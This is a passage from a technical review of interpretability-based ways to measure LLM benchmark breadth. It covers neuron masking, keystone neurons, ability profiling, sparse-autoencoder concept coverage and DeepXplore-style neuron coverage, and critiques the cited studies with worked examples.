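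Their explanation holds only if the ARC set contains most of the neurons important for GSM8K, even though ARC is a science test. This is possible because a neuron enters the set if it is active on a single item, so a modest number of calculation questions might be enough. But the ARC set is probably also larger. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same number of neurons, the published indices correspond to about 22,900 active neurons for ARC and 16,100 for GSM8K. If Cao and colleagues masked every neuron active on at least one item, they removed considerably more neurons with the ARC set. Their random control matches the size of each set separately, so it does not correct for the difference in size between the two sets.

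The benchmarks may also differ in how easily any damage lowers their scores. A GSM8K answer is usually a chain of calculations that one wrong step can spoil, whereas an ARC answer only requires the model to pick the right option. If each token has a 99% chance of being acceptable after the damage, an answer that depends on one token stays correct 99% of the time, and one that depends on 100 tokens about 37% of the time. A model that guesses will also get about a quarter of four-option questions right but almost no word problems.

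General damage could therefore lower GSM8K scores steeply whichever set is masked. ARC scores might fall rapidly only when ARC's own set is masked, because that set includes neurons for comparing options and writing an option letter. Together, these effects would produce the same pattern even if the ARC set contained no neurons for mathematics.

### Ninety neurons that every task needs

Another possibility is that the masked sets contain neurons that every task needs. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found such neurons in 19 open models with between 0.5 billion and about 47 billion parameters. They call them *keystone neurons* and find them in four steps:

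1. They give the model one prompt for each of four kinds of task: general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a word problem in Chinese.
2. For each prompt, they average the size of every neuron's value over the tokens of the answer, ignoring its sign.
3. Within each part of each layer, they keep the neurons with the highest averages, and then keep only those that appear in the top group for all four prompts.
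4. They rank the remaining neurons and mask a growing share from the top of the list until the model's performance collapses.

They use "neuron" more broadly than Cao and colleagues, to include channels in the attention layers. By their count, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 1.25 million neurons, of which 90, or 0.0072%, are keystone neurons. The number varies widely between models, from 22 in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, but it is usually below 0.2% of the total. Which neurons are keystone neurons depends little on the exact prompts. With five separate groups of prompts, the keystone sets of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shared an average of 97% of their combined neurons.

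The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different neurons masked. MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, MGSM contains word problems in several languages, and EvalPlus tests programming.

| Treatment | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| 90 random neurons set to zero | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |
| 90 keystone neurons set to zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
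| 90 keystone neurons set to their mean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

It is striking how few neurons must be switched off to make performance collapse, and how little harm switching off the same number of random neurons does. The collapse itself is expected, since the search stops only when it occurs. The result with the mean rules out the simplest objection to zeroing, that these neurons merely supply a large constant. Their values vary relatively little from token to token, but that variation seems to be essential. Multiplying their values by a number somewhat above or below 1 also damaged two Qwen2.5 models much more than doing the same to random neurons.

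A model that had only lost its knowledge could still score about 25% on MMLU by guessing, so the damaged model, which scored 0%, must be failing to give usable answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ability to predict ordinary text also broke down. Its perplexity on a collection of web text rose from about 12 to 522, which means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 522 equally likely tokens instead of 12. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also fell to zero on all four benchmarks, but its perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so it kept much of its ability to predict text.

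These neurons could have a large effect on Cao and colleagues' experiment. Even if all 90 were feed-forward neurons, they would make up only 0.4% of an ARC set of 22,900, but they could cause the entire fall in accuracy while the other 99.6% might do nothing. They would hardly change the count or any benchmark's index, however, because 90 neurons are only 0.02% of the model's feed-forward neurons. A masking test can therefore show that a set contains some vital neurons without showing that the model needs the thousands of others that determine the count.

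The results do not fit the strongest version of this alternative, in which both sets contain all the neurons that every task needs. Masking the GSM8K set should then have made ARC performance collapse too, but it fell only gradually. Perhaps only the ARC set contained enough of these neurons, or perhaps neither did. Cao and colleagues masked only feed-forward neurons and ranked them by their contribution to the output token, while Ji and colleagues also masked attention channels and ranked all neurons by the size of their values. Neither paper measures how much the two kinds of set overlap.

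Masking only the neurons active on both ARC and GSM8K would help to show whether they serve mathematics or are necessary for every task. If they serve mathematics, accuracy should fall mainly on the ARC questions that require calculation and hardly change on HellaSwag, which requires very little. If they are necessary for every task, accuracy should fall on all kinds of questions. Researchers could also exclude the keystone neurons from the two sets and check whether masking the rest still produces the asymmetry.

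Ji and colleagues' random controls give some support to the idea that masking neurons disrupts long answers more easily than short ones. Masking 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B left its MMLU accuracy almost unchanged (82.1% before, 82.4% after) but lowered its MATH500 accuracy from 94.2% to 63.8%. The pattern is inconsistent, because accuracy on the MGSM word problems rose slightly, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost only one percentage point on MATH500. Still, masking can lower a mathematics score by 30 points even when the neurons are chosen at random.

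### Neurons that lower performance

Some neurons that influence an answer make it worse. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, looked for feed-forward neurons that help a model with a task and for others that hinder it. They turned each task into multiple-choice questions and scored the neurons by their effect on the probability of the correct option relative to the others:

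P(correct) = e^s(correct) / [e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^s(C) + e^s(D)]

Here s(A) is the score the model gives to option A, and likewise for the other three options. A neuron that raises all four scores equally does not count as helping, though it would under Cao and colleagues' contribution score.

Li and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect with integrated gradients, the method that Dai and colleagues applied to knowledge neurons. They asked every question three times with the options in a different order, so that a lucky guess would count for less. They discarded neurons that helped on some questions and hindered on others. They called the highest-scoring of the remaining neurons "good" and the lowest-scoring "bad".

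Li and colleagues then tested the neurons by doubling the values of the good ones and setting the bad ones to zero to improve performance, and doing the reverse to lower it. The four tasks were recognising names, dividing sentences into phrases, classifying sentiment and commonsense reasoning. Using two Llama-2 models and Baichuan 2-7B, they report that their method controlled performance on several tasks better than earlier methods did. This supports the existence of harmful neurons, but because they changed both groups at once, we cannot tell how much of the effect comes from the bad ones.

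Activation coverage also counts neurons that are active when the model answers wrongly, so it cannot distinguish helpful neurons from harmful ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 20.5% of GSM8K wrong, and masking the neurons that pushed it towards those wrong answers might raise its accuracy. Li and colleagues selected neurons by gradients rather than by a layer-wise threshold, so their results do not show how many of the neurons in an activation count are harmful.

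### Starting from named abilities

Kim and colleagues' Benchmark Profiling also removes parts of a model and measures the effect, but it starts from named abilities instead of benchmarks. It covers ten:

- analogical reasoning
- commonsense and causal reasoning
- recall of details from a passage
- deductive reasoning
- inductive reasoning
- recall of stored knowledge
- quantitative reasoning
- understanding relationships between things in a passage
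- spatial and geometrical reasoning
- reasoning about time

For each ability, they use their 2,000 diagnostic questions to find the weights that matter most. Weights are much smaller units than neurons, since each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 12,288 of them. The importance of a weight θ is

importance = |∂L/∂θ × θ|

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model answers the questions. The gradient ∂L/∂θ is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. Setting the weight to zero changes it by its full value, so the product estimates how much the loss would change. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 3 has an importance of 0.06. Because the formula ignores the sign, it also selects weights whose removal would improve the answers.

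For each ability, Kim and colleagues zero 1.024% of the feed-forward weights, or about 58 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They leave the attention layers alone because changing them does too much damage. When they zeroed the same share of all weights for contextual recall, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 10.2%, compared with 73.5% when they zeroed only feed-forward weights. On one GSM8K problem, the model with damaged attention layers repeated multiplications and divisions endlessly, while the model with only feed-forward damage wrote fluently but got the wrong answer.

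They express the effect on each benchmark as an *Ability Impact Score*:

impact = (P − Pₐ) / (P − chance)

P is the intact model's accuracy, Pₐ is its accuracy without the weights for ability a, and chance is the accuracy of blind guessing. On a four-option test, a fall from 85% to 82% gives an impact of 3/60, or 0.05.

The table summarises the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all ten benchmarks. The averages are over the ten abilities.

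| Benchmark | Answer format | Average impact | Highest impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | written program | 0.193 | 0.328 (relationships) |
| MBPP | written program | 0.113 | 0.132 (inductive) |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | short written answer | 0.070 | 0.094 (spatial) |
| GSM8K | written solution | 0.068 | 0.091 (stored knowledge) |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | multiple choice | 0.045 | 0.069 (quantitative) |
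| CommonsenseQA | multiple choice | 0.042 | 0.064 (inductive) |
| HellaSwag | multiple choice | 0.032 | 0.041 (inductive) |
| ARC-Challenge | multiple choice | 0.021 | 0.040 (analogical) |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | multiple choice | 0.014 | 0.034 (inductive) |
| LogiQA | multiple choice | 0.013 | 0.033 (causal and time) |

Kim and colleagues find that programming benchmarks draw on the widest range of abilities. Programs may depend on many abilities, but part of this result may arise simply because a single error can make a program fail. The averages suggest this explanation because they are higher for all four benchmarks that require a written answer than for any of the six multiple-choice benchmarks. A control that sets equally many random weights to zero could separate the two explanations, but Kim and colleagues do not report one.

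The same scores help explain the ARC and GSM8K puzzle. GSM8K has a higher impact score than ARC for all ten abilities, including analogical reasoning, where ARC has its highest score. GSM8K is therefore more sensitive to damage in this model, and a larger fall on GSM8K than on ARC is weak evidence that the masked neurons serve mathematics. Cao and colleagues also found that performance on ARC fell much faster when they masked the ARC set than when they masked the GSM8K set. This result is more informative because it compares the same benchmark under two treatments.

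Small differences between the impact scores are weak evidence because some of the scores conflict with the published accuracies. Removing the weights for contextual recall lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 73.5% on GSM8K and from 17.9% to 12.0% on NQ-Open. The formula gives impacts of 0.049 and 0.33, but the paper lists 0.072 and 0.088. For quantitative reasoning, the listed scores are also higher than the formula gives for GSM8K and lower for NQ-Open. Even if all the GSM8K scores are too high by the same factor, GSM8K is still more sensitive than ARC for nine of the ten abilities, and the two are almost tied on the tenth.

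The negative scores are also weak evidence for Kim and colleagues' interpretation that abilities irrelevant to a task can hurt performance on it. The lowest score is −0.0098, for stored knowledge on LogiQA. Since chance is 25% on this benchmark, that is a gain in accuracy of less than 0.75 percentage points, which could easily be noise.

They also profiled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared the profiles for each benchmark on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64, which they describe as broad consistency. But a profile spread equally over all ten abilities would score 0.69 against one spread equally over only five of them. Two profiles can therefore score 0.64 even when one gives no weight to half the abilities, so the abilities a benchmark seems to require may depend a good deal on the model.

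### What the ability labels assume

Unlike activation coverage, Benchmark Profiling names the abilities it measures, but the names are accurate only if the diagnostic questions test those abilities. Ten human reviewers each labelled 50 questions and chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time, with a range of 74% to 100% for individual abilities. This shows that people recognise what most of the questions are supposed to test, but not that the model uses that ability to answer them. For instance, a model might solve an analogy by word association, and the weights identified as important would then be the ones for word association.

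The labels are also accurate only if the selected weights are specific to one ability. All the diagnostic questions are multiple-choice and come from the same language model, so the weights for reading options and picking a letter could rank high for all ten abilities. Kim and colleagues accept some overlap because human abilities overlap too, but argue that the sets of weights are still distinct enough to interpret. Their paper doesn't report a direct check, which would be to run each damaged model on all ten sets of diagnostic questions. If the labels are right, removing the weights for deductive reasoning should lower scores on the deductive questions most, and the same pattern should hold for the other nine abilities.

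A list of ten also limits how much breadth the method can detect. Knowledge of medicine and knowledge of law, for example, both count as recall of stored knowledge. Activation coverage does not have this limit, which is one of its advantages.

### An experiment that would test the proxy

A direct test would combine the two approaches by using the counting rule to select neurons for an independently tested ability, masking them, and checking whether performance drops only on items that require that ability.

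Arithmetic would be a good place to start because researchers can write pairs of questions that differ in little else. One question might give the doses for three patients and ask for the total, while its partner gives the same text and asks for the second patient's dose. The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Use half of the pairs to select neurons that are active on the arithmetic questions and inactive on their partners, with the same contribution score and threshold as in the count.
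2. Remove any keystone neurons from the set.
3. Replace the remaining neurons by their means over a broad collection of text, and confirm on the other half of the pairs that arithmetic suffers while reading does not.
4. Have people grade items from existing benchmarks for whether they require arithmetic, without knowing the masking results.
5. Run the masked model on these items, comparing items with the same answer format and similar accuracy before masking.
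6. Repeat the test with random neurons from the same layers that are about equally active.

The specific effect of masking is how much more scores fall on items that require the ability than on other items, minus the same difference when random neurons are masked. For example, suppose masking the selected neurons lowers scores by 30 percentage points on arithmetic items and 6 on other items, while masking random neurons lowers them by 4 and 3. The specific effect is then (30 − 6) − (4 − 3), or 23 points.

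The researchers should also repeat the procedure with an unrelated ability, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. If the neurons are specific, the results should cross:

| Masked neurons | Arithmetic items | Pronoun items |
|---|---|---|
| For arithmetic | large fall | small fall |
| For pronouns | small fall | large fall |
| Random | small fall | small fall |

A difference in fragility could not produce this pattern, since the more fragile items would suffer more in every row.

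Success with two abilities would support the idea that abilities have identifiable neurons and that the threshold can find them. To test whether activation coverage reflects a benchmark's breadth, researchers would need to extend the procedure to dozens of abilities. For each benchmark, they would count the abilities for which masking the associated neurons has a clear, specific effect, then compare that count with coverage measured on the same number of items per benchmark. If benchmarks with higher coverage consistently depend on more abilities, coverage is a useful proxy for breadth, at least in that model. If they don't, the proxy may be wrong, or masking may have missed some abilities because other components compensated for the lost neurons.

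## Counting learned features instead of neurons

Masking can show that a model needs certain neurons, but not that a single neuron is the right unit for measuring an ability. If neurons respond to several unrelated things, counting them would be misleading even with a threshold that selected exactly the neurons a model needs. Some researchers therefore count *features*, which are directions in a model's activations that a second network learns, hoping that each represents a single concept.

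### Several meanings per neuron

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) estimated how many meanings each neuron has. For each neuron, they collected the passages of chat and web text that activated it most. One language-model agent listed everything these passages might have in common, a second split the list into single conditions, and a third grouped the conditions by meaning. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 groups, depending on the layer. Those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged between 2.2 and 2.5.

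The exact counts are uncertain because the first agent deliberately kept every plausible cue, which tends to raise them, and because they depend on how the grouping method separates one meaning from another. Still, neurons averaged more than two meanings in each of the twelve layers that Liu and colleagues examined, which is hard to reconcile with one neuron per ability.

A single concept can also be spread across several neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". In one layer, the model activated three neurons for the colour, each of which also responded to other things. They found no neuron in that layer dedicated to the colour.

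A layer with three neurons is enough to show how this breaks the count. Suppose that three abilities produce these neuron values:

| Ability | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding prices | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Resolving pronouns | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Translating colour words | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If every neuron with an activation above zero counts as active, a benchmark of price problems activates two neurons. Adding pronoun questions tests a second ability but leaves the count at two, because both abilities use the same neurons in different proportions. A benchmark of only colour words activates three, so the count is higher for a test of one ability than for a test of two.

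### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations. It describes each activation vector x as a combination of a few features:

1. An encoder matrix, Wₑ, multiplies x and gives every feature a score.
2. A sparsity rule, S, sets most scores to zero. A top-k rule keeps the k highest, while a rule called JumpReLU keeps scores above a learned threshold.
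3. A decoder matrix, W_d, multiplies each remaining score by that feature's output direction and adds up the results to reconstruct x.

In symbols:

f = S(Wₑx) and W_d f ≈ x

Training adjusts the matrices so that the SAE reconstructs x accurately with few active features. Researchers usually give the SAE many more features than x has numbers, so it can store separate directions for things that share neurons. A language model can then label each feature.

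In the three-neuron example, an SAE might learn the directions (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 1), each scaled to length one. The features would get these scores:

| Ability in use | Price feature | Pronoun feature | Colour feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding prices | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Resolving pronouns | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Translating colour words | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Keeping only the highest score in each row picks the right feature every time. The feature counts are then correct: one for price problems, two for prices and pronouns together, and one for colour words.

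However, an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations compactly, without any information about abilities. If price problems usually include a dollar sign, the SAE may learn a feature for dollar signs.

### The feature-based index

Cao and colleagues computed a second version of their index by counting SAE features instead of neurons. They used existing SAEs for two base models (models without chat training), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. One SAE reads the residual stream after each layer, so the feature count, unlike the neuron count, also reflects the output of the attention layers. Each SAE has about 128,000 features, for a total of roughly four million in Llama.

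A feature's score is its activation as the model writes each token of an answer. Cao and colleagues keep the 50 highest scores in each layer and compute the index as they do for neurons. If those 50 are chosen from all the answer's tokens together, as they appear to be in the neuron count, an item can activate at most 1,600 of Llama's features, or about 0.04%.

The table compares the feature-based index with the neuron-based index for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the Llama model:

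| Benchmark | Items | Neurons, Llama (chat) | Features, Llama (base) | Features, Gemma (base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.5% | 0.40% | 0.37% |
| MBPP | 500 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 5.0% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| MATH | 5,000 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| BBH | 6,511 | 9.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 18.0% | 13.0% | 9.6% |

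For Llama, the benchmarks rank in almost the same order whether neurons or features are counted, but ARC-Challenge has a clearly higher index than MATH when features are counted. This fits the earlier sign that MATH problems are rather alike. BBH's low value in Gemma is harder to interpret because the BBH figures may cover fewer items than the table suggests. Cao and colleagues cut inputs off at 2,048 tokens and excluded BBH tasks that would have lost much of their text.

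This index, too, depends on benchmark size and the choice of cut-off. In Llama, MMLU's index is about 7 times GSM8K's with 50 places per layer, 9 times with ten, and 12 times with a cut-off at 90% of the layer's highest score. Cao and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.984 between the indices from different cut-offs, so the order is much more stable than the ratios.

They decline to compare models with this version because they conclude that a fair comparison isn't possible. Few public SAEs exist, training new ones is expensive, and every layer of every model needs its own. Reconstruction loss, which measures how far the SAE's output is from the original activations, is another reason for caution. It was between 3.5 and 4.7 for Gemma but only about 0.03 for Llama. Some of this gap may come from differences in the scale of the two models' activations, but a feature count is less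 reliable when the SAE reconstructs the activations poorly.

Cao and colleagues say that the feature-based index shows a similar trend to their Utility Law, which holds that better models have a lower index. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the pattern reverses on MATH, where Gemma has both the higher accuracy (20.8% against 15.1%) and the higher index.

### Coverage of named concepts

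Features can have labels, which are lost when the features are only counted. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, December 2025, revised June 2026) uses these labels to list the concepts a benchmark covers and those it lacks. The paper calls each SAE feature a concept.

For each item i and concept c, they average the concept's activation over the tokens of the item's input:

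s(c, i) = total activation of c on item i / number of tokens in i

This prevents long items from dominating. They then compare the concept's total over the benchmark with the average total of all concepts:

coverage(c) = Σᵢ s(c, i) / average over all concepts of Σᵢ s(c, i)

A coverage of 1 means that the concept is as active as the benchmark's average concept. For a suite of benchmarks, they average a concept's coverage over all of them, counting zero where the concept is inactive, and classify it as *missing* if the average is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. Of the remaining concepts, they call the lowest tenth under-represented and the highest tenth over-represented.

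Under these rules, a concept with a coverage of 0.05 in one of a suite's ten benchmarks and zero in the rest counts as missing, although it was active, because its average is only 0.005. Even a well-balanced suite would have "under-represented" concepts, because the other two groups are fixed tenths.

A separate score measures the model's weakness. If m(i) is the model's result on item i, from 0 to 1, then

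model score(c) = Σᵢ m(i) × s(c, i) / Σᵢ s(c, i)

This is the model's average result, with more weight on items where the concept is more active.

For example, suppose a benchmark contains two multiplication problems about football tickets, and the model gets only the first one right:

| Concept | Activation on item 1 (right) | Activation on item 2 (wrong) | Coverage | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
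| Football | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Multiplication | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Contract law | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Unlike activation coverage, this method uses the strength of each activation and has no quota. Duplicating every item would leave all the scores unchanged, so they don't automatically rise with benchmark size. But the method gives no total for breadth, because the average coverage over all concepts is always 1.

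### What the benchmarks lacked

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five open models. Their main results come from one SAE at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ten benchmarks covering factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias.

A few concepts were covered far more than the rest. The most over-represented included English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams, and the start of a new conversation or topic. The least covered concepts included keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay, and references to the user's own messages.

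They classified 314 concepts, about 1%, as missing from the suite. These included the assistant explaining why it needs more information, the assistant explaining its limitations, and regulatory compliance.

A single benchmark leaves out much more. All but one of the ten lacked at least 30% of the concepts, but some missing concepts are outside a benchmark's scope, as football is for a mathematics test. Bohacek and colleagues therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to identify the missing concepts within each benchmark's scope. AGI Eval, a collection of exam questions, lacked a concept for the thorough and objective assessment of evidence. Social IQA, a test of social reasoning, lacked one for instructions about how someone should behave.

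Some of these gaps may arise because the formula averages over the input. A feature for an assistant explaining its limitations would be most active in the assistant's reply, so a question can require such an explanation without activating the feature. The AGI Eval result raises a similar doubt, because an exam question may call for weighing evidence without mentioning it.

### How well the findings hold up

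Bohacek and colleagues checked the stability of their scores by repeating the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of every benchmark's items. The standard deviation was 0.025 for coverage and 0.014 for model scores, so the results do not depend on a few items. The researchers do not give separate figures for rare concepts, for which a few items could matter more.

They also repeated the Llama analysis using activations and an SAE from Gemma-2-2B. The scores had similar distributions, and the best and worst concepts fell under similar themes, but individual concepts did not match one to one. For instance, Llama's SAE has a feature for explaining how long something takes, while the nearest one in Gemma's covers dates and number sequences in general. The comparison supports broad findings, such as that benchmarks test refusals too little, more than claims that one particular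 concept is missing.

In another check, removing the 100 items most closely associated with the best-scoring concepts lowered the median model score by 0.6%, and removing those associated with the worst-scoring concepts raised it by 1.3%. Both changes would happen even if every label were wrong. They follow almost directly from the formula, because items that give a concept a high score are mostly items the model got right.

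The paper also cites known weaknesses of language models as support. Low-scoring concepts included time, palindromes and the addition sign, which all fit problems that others had observed. But with more than 45,000 concepts to search, some matches are probably due to chance, and the paper does not estimate how many.

The best check of the labels involved SWE-Bench, a test of repairing software. In the analysis using Qwen3-4B, compilation and computer security were among the benchmark's most under-represented concepts. SWE-Bench draws on twelve software projects, and none of them is a compiler or a security tool. Anyone can verify this from the list of projects, so it is independent evidence that the labels identified a real gap in subject matter.

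### Is a concept a capability?

A list of named features is easier to test than a total. A tester who learns that a benchmark activates 5% of a model's neurons has nothing specific to dispute, but one who learns that the benchmark lacks computer security can look for security questions and add some.

But many concepts are topics or markers of style, and knowing them is not an ability. English Premier League football is a topic, while iterating through a sequence in a program is closer to a skill, though text that describes a loop may activate that feature too. In the ticket example, both problems require multiplication, yet football has twice the coverage of multiplication. The model also appears stronger on football than on multiplication, although football had nothing to do with its mistake.

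Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's activation does not imply competence in it. They use activation only to decide which concepts a result counts toward. They also warn that a concept may score badly just because it appears in the hardest questions, and that the method cannot detect anything the SAE has not learned to represent. Benchmark Profiling starts from named abilities instead, but it covers only ten.

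Counting well-covered concepts would therefore measure how broad a benchmark's subject matter is more directly than which capabilities it tests. To estimate the capabilities tested, researchers would still need to establish which concepts correspond to abilities and whether an item requires them.

### Features with several meanings

SAE features are more specific than the activations they come from, but many still respond to more than one thing. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B, using texts in labelled classes. For each class, they found the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured how many of these units all the classes shared. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in the original model and 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features. A larger SAE, with 65,000 features,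 had less overlap on all five datasets.

Shared units may still respond differently to each class, for example weakly to nouns and strongly to verbs. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the full range of each unit's activations. Their separability score is 0 if the ranges are identical for every class and 1 if they do not overlap at all:

| Dataset | Original model | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
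|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

The improvement is consistent, but part of it may come from the scoring rule. A unit gets a perfect score of 1 if all its activations fall in one class, which can easily happen to a feature that is rarely active. Fereidouni and colleagues also compare SAE features with single numbers in the residual stream, which they call neurons, so the result does not show that SAE features are more specific than the feed-forward neurons in an activation count.

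Their attempts to remove one class from the model while sparing the others are more relevant to counting. When they reduced activations selectively, according to how typical each value was of the class, using SAE features was more precise than using the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set whole features or units to zero, features were better in only 19 of 40. Much of the advantage of features therefore depends on how strongly they respond, which a count of active features leaves out.

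Features may also change when researchers retrain the network that finds them. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. They trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run. With a million features, only about 22,000 had one. A feature count can therefore depend on the size and training of the added network, whereas a model's neurons are fixed.

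### The case for keeping neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. Two thirds of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, these copies made up 16% of the features and 59% of the activations in one transcoder, and 39% of the features and 65% of the activations in another. Counting transcoder features in the later layers would therefore partly be counting neurons. Copies were much less common in early layers.

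They also compared neurons with transcoder features in a probing test, which asks how well a single unit can sort texts into two classes. The test has 113 tasks, covering things like sentiment, factual recall, programming code and toxic language. For each task, they did the following at every layer:

1. They recorded the activations on about 1,000 training texts, treating a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate units.
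2. They chose the unit whose average activation differed most between the two classes.
3. They fitted a simple classifier to that unit alone and tested it on new texts.

The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random text from the target class above a random text from the other class. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
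| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.856 | 0.845 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.851 | 0.780 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.834 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.833 | 0.794 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.811 | 0.762 |

Neurons matched or beat transcoder features in all eight models. Their lead in Llama 3.1 8B is only 0.011, with a stated uncertainty of 0.007, so that result can fairly be called a tie. The scores in both columns are somewhat inflated because Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best layer for each task after seeing the test scores.

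In a further experiment, the researchers probed for 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The chosen neurons had an average probing score of 0.988, but the text that activated each one most almost never contained the pair. For transcoder features, the most activating text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases. A neuron with a high probing score can therefore help detect a concept while mainly responding to something else, which is enough for sorting texts but not for counting concepts.

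A neuron's specificity also depends on how active it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which of the two units another excerpt activated. The model was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when the excerpts were those that activated each unit most, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when the excerpts came from a unit's whole range of activity.

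This is encouraging for a rule that keeps only the top 0.1% of scores, but the test used each neuron's own strongest activations, while the rule compares a neuron with others in its layer. A neuron can rank first in its layer at a value that is only moderate for that neuron, and at moderate values it may have several meanings.

The number of active neurons is not the number of abilities, even when the neurons have a clear function. Feucht and colleagues, whose work Shabalin and Piotrowski build on, traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the transcoder features that copy these neurons cut accuracy on additions from 94.3% to 30.6%. This is good evidence that an ability can have identifiable neurons, but counting neurons would give 28 for this one ability.

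Researchers who still count neurons have a good reason to set a separate cut-off for each layer. In the Qwen 3 models, the value a neuron needed to be among the most active in its layer grew about tenfold from early to late layers, so a single cut-off for the whole model would favour neurons in the late layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this growth to the increasing size of the residual stream, which these models do not offset by rescaling the feed-forward output. The measurement used raw values, so the growth may differ for contribution scores.

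## Neuron coverage as a guide to finding faults

Software engineers counted active neurons years before anyone applied the idea to benchmarks. They did so to judge whether a set of test inputs was thorough enough to reveal a neural network's faults, and they have since checked whether a higher count means a better test set.

Finding faults and sampling abilities are different aims. A thousand long-division problems that a model gets wrong reveal a serious fault but test only one ability, while a broad benchmark reveals no fault if the model answers everything correctly. A count of activated neurons could therefore be a poor guide for one aim and still be a good guide for the other.

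### From lines of code to neurons

*Code coverage* is the share of a program that a set of tests runs. In its simplest form, testers divide the number of lines executed at least once by the total number of lines. Suppose a shop's program works out postage with two lines:

1. For parcels of up to 20 kg, charge £5.
2. For heavier parcels, charge £5 minus £1 for every kilogram above 20.

The "minus" should be "plus". Tests with parcels of 2, 5 and 12 kg never run the second line, so more tests like these would not reveal the bug. Code coverage shows the tester that the line has not run, and a single test with a 25 kg parcel then gives a fee of £0, which is clearly wrong. Full coverage does not guarantee that a program is correct, because a line may fail only for certain values.

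Pei, Cao and colleagues carried this idea over to neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017). They count a neuron as covered if at least one test input raises its value above a threshold t, fixed in advance:

neuron coverage = number of neurons with h > t on at least one input / number of neurons

DeepXplore also creates test inputs. It uses gradients to gradually alter an input so that several networks trained for the same task disagree and more of their neurons activate. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the altered input. The resulting inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. Retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3%.

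These results show that the search raised coverage and found errors, but not that coverage helped find them. The search also rewarded disagreement directly, and that reward alone might have been enough to find the errors.

Another problem with a fixed threshold is that its value can determine whether a test set seems almost complete or badly inadequate. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage in ten image-recognition networks. With a threshold of 0.3, 10,000 test images covered 99.95% of the neurons in a 54-layer network. With a threshold of 0.9, the same images covered 20.4%.

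### DeepGauge's top-k rule

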